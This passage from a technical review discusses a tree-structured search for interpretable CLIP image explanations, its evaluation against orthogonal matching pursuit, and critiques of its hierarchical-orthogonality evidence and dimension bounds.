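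To explain an image, the method moves down the tree. At each step it searches only the children of the current node, and it keeps several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong. The main baseline applies orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that refits all the chosen entries after each step, to the same dictionary without the tree. The other designs lack this kind of control, in which the entries are identical and only the search differs.

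On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, the tree search chose entries on the correct path more often than the flat search did. Its classification accuracy was similar when there was plenty of training data and better than that of the other interpretable methods when there were few images per class. The tree search's concepts also matched the correct path better when SigLIP replaced CLIP.

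Some of this advantage comes from the scoring. The correct answer is always a path, and the tree search can only return paths, while the flat search can mix entries from unrelated branches. If the tree search mistakes a cat for a dog, it still gets credit for animal, mammal and carnivore. Repeating the test with classes grouped at random would show how much of the advantage comes from the meaning of the hierarchy rather than from the restriction to paths.

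Hierarchical orthogonality motivated the method, but Nguyen and colleagues impose it only on their artificial data. In CLIP, they measure it and find cosines close to zero between each parent and its child-minus-parent differences. Random pairings gave cosines clearly further from zero, which supports the finding. But each parent here is the average of its children, and this alone makes the dot products between a parent and its differences average to zero.

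Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a tree of depth $L$ with $b$ children per node needs at least $L + b - 1$ dimensions, if every child-minus-parent difference is orthogonal to the parent and siblings form a regular simplex. For WordNet, with 14 levels and up to 25 children, this gives 38, far below CLIP's 768. But the bound counts only one path and one family of siblings, so it allows different branches to reuse the same directions. The exact theory of Park and colleagues requires mutually exclusive concepts to have linearly independent vectors, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need at least 1,000 dimensions. CLIP therefore can't represent all of them exactly under that theory, even if every child-minus-parent difference is orthogonal to its parent.
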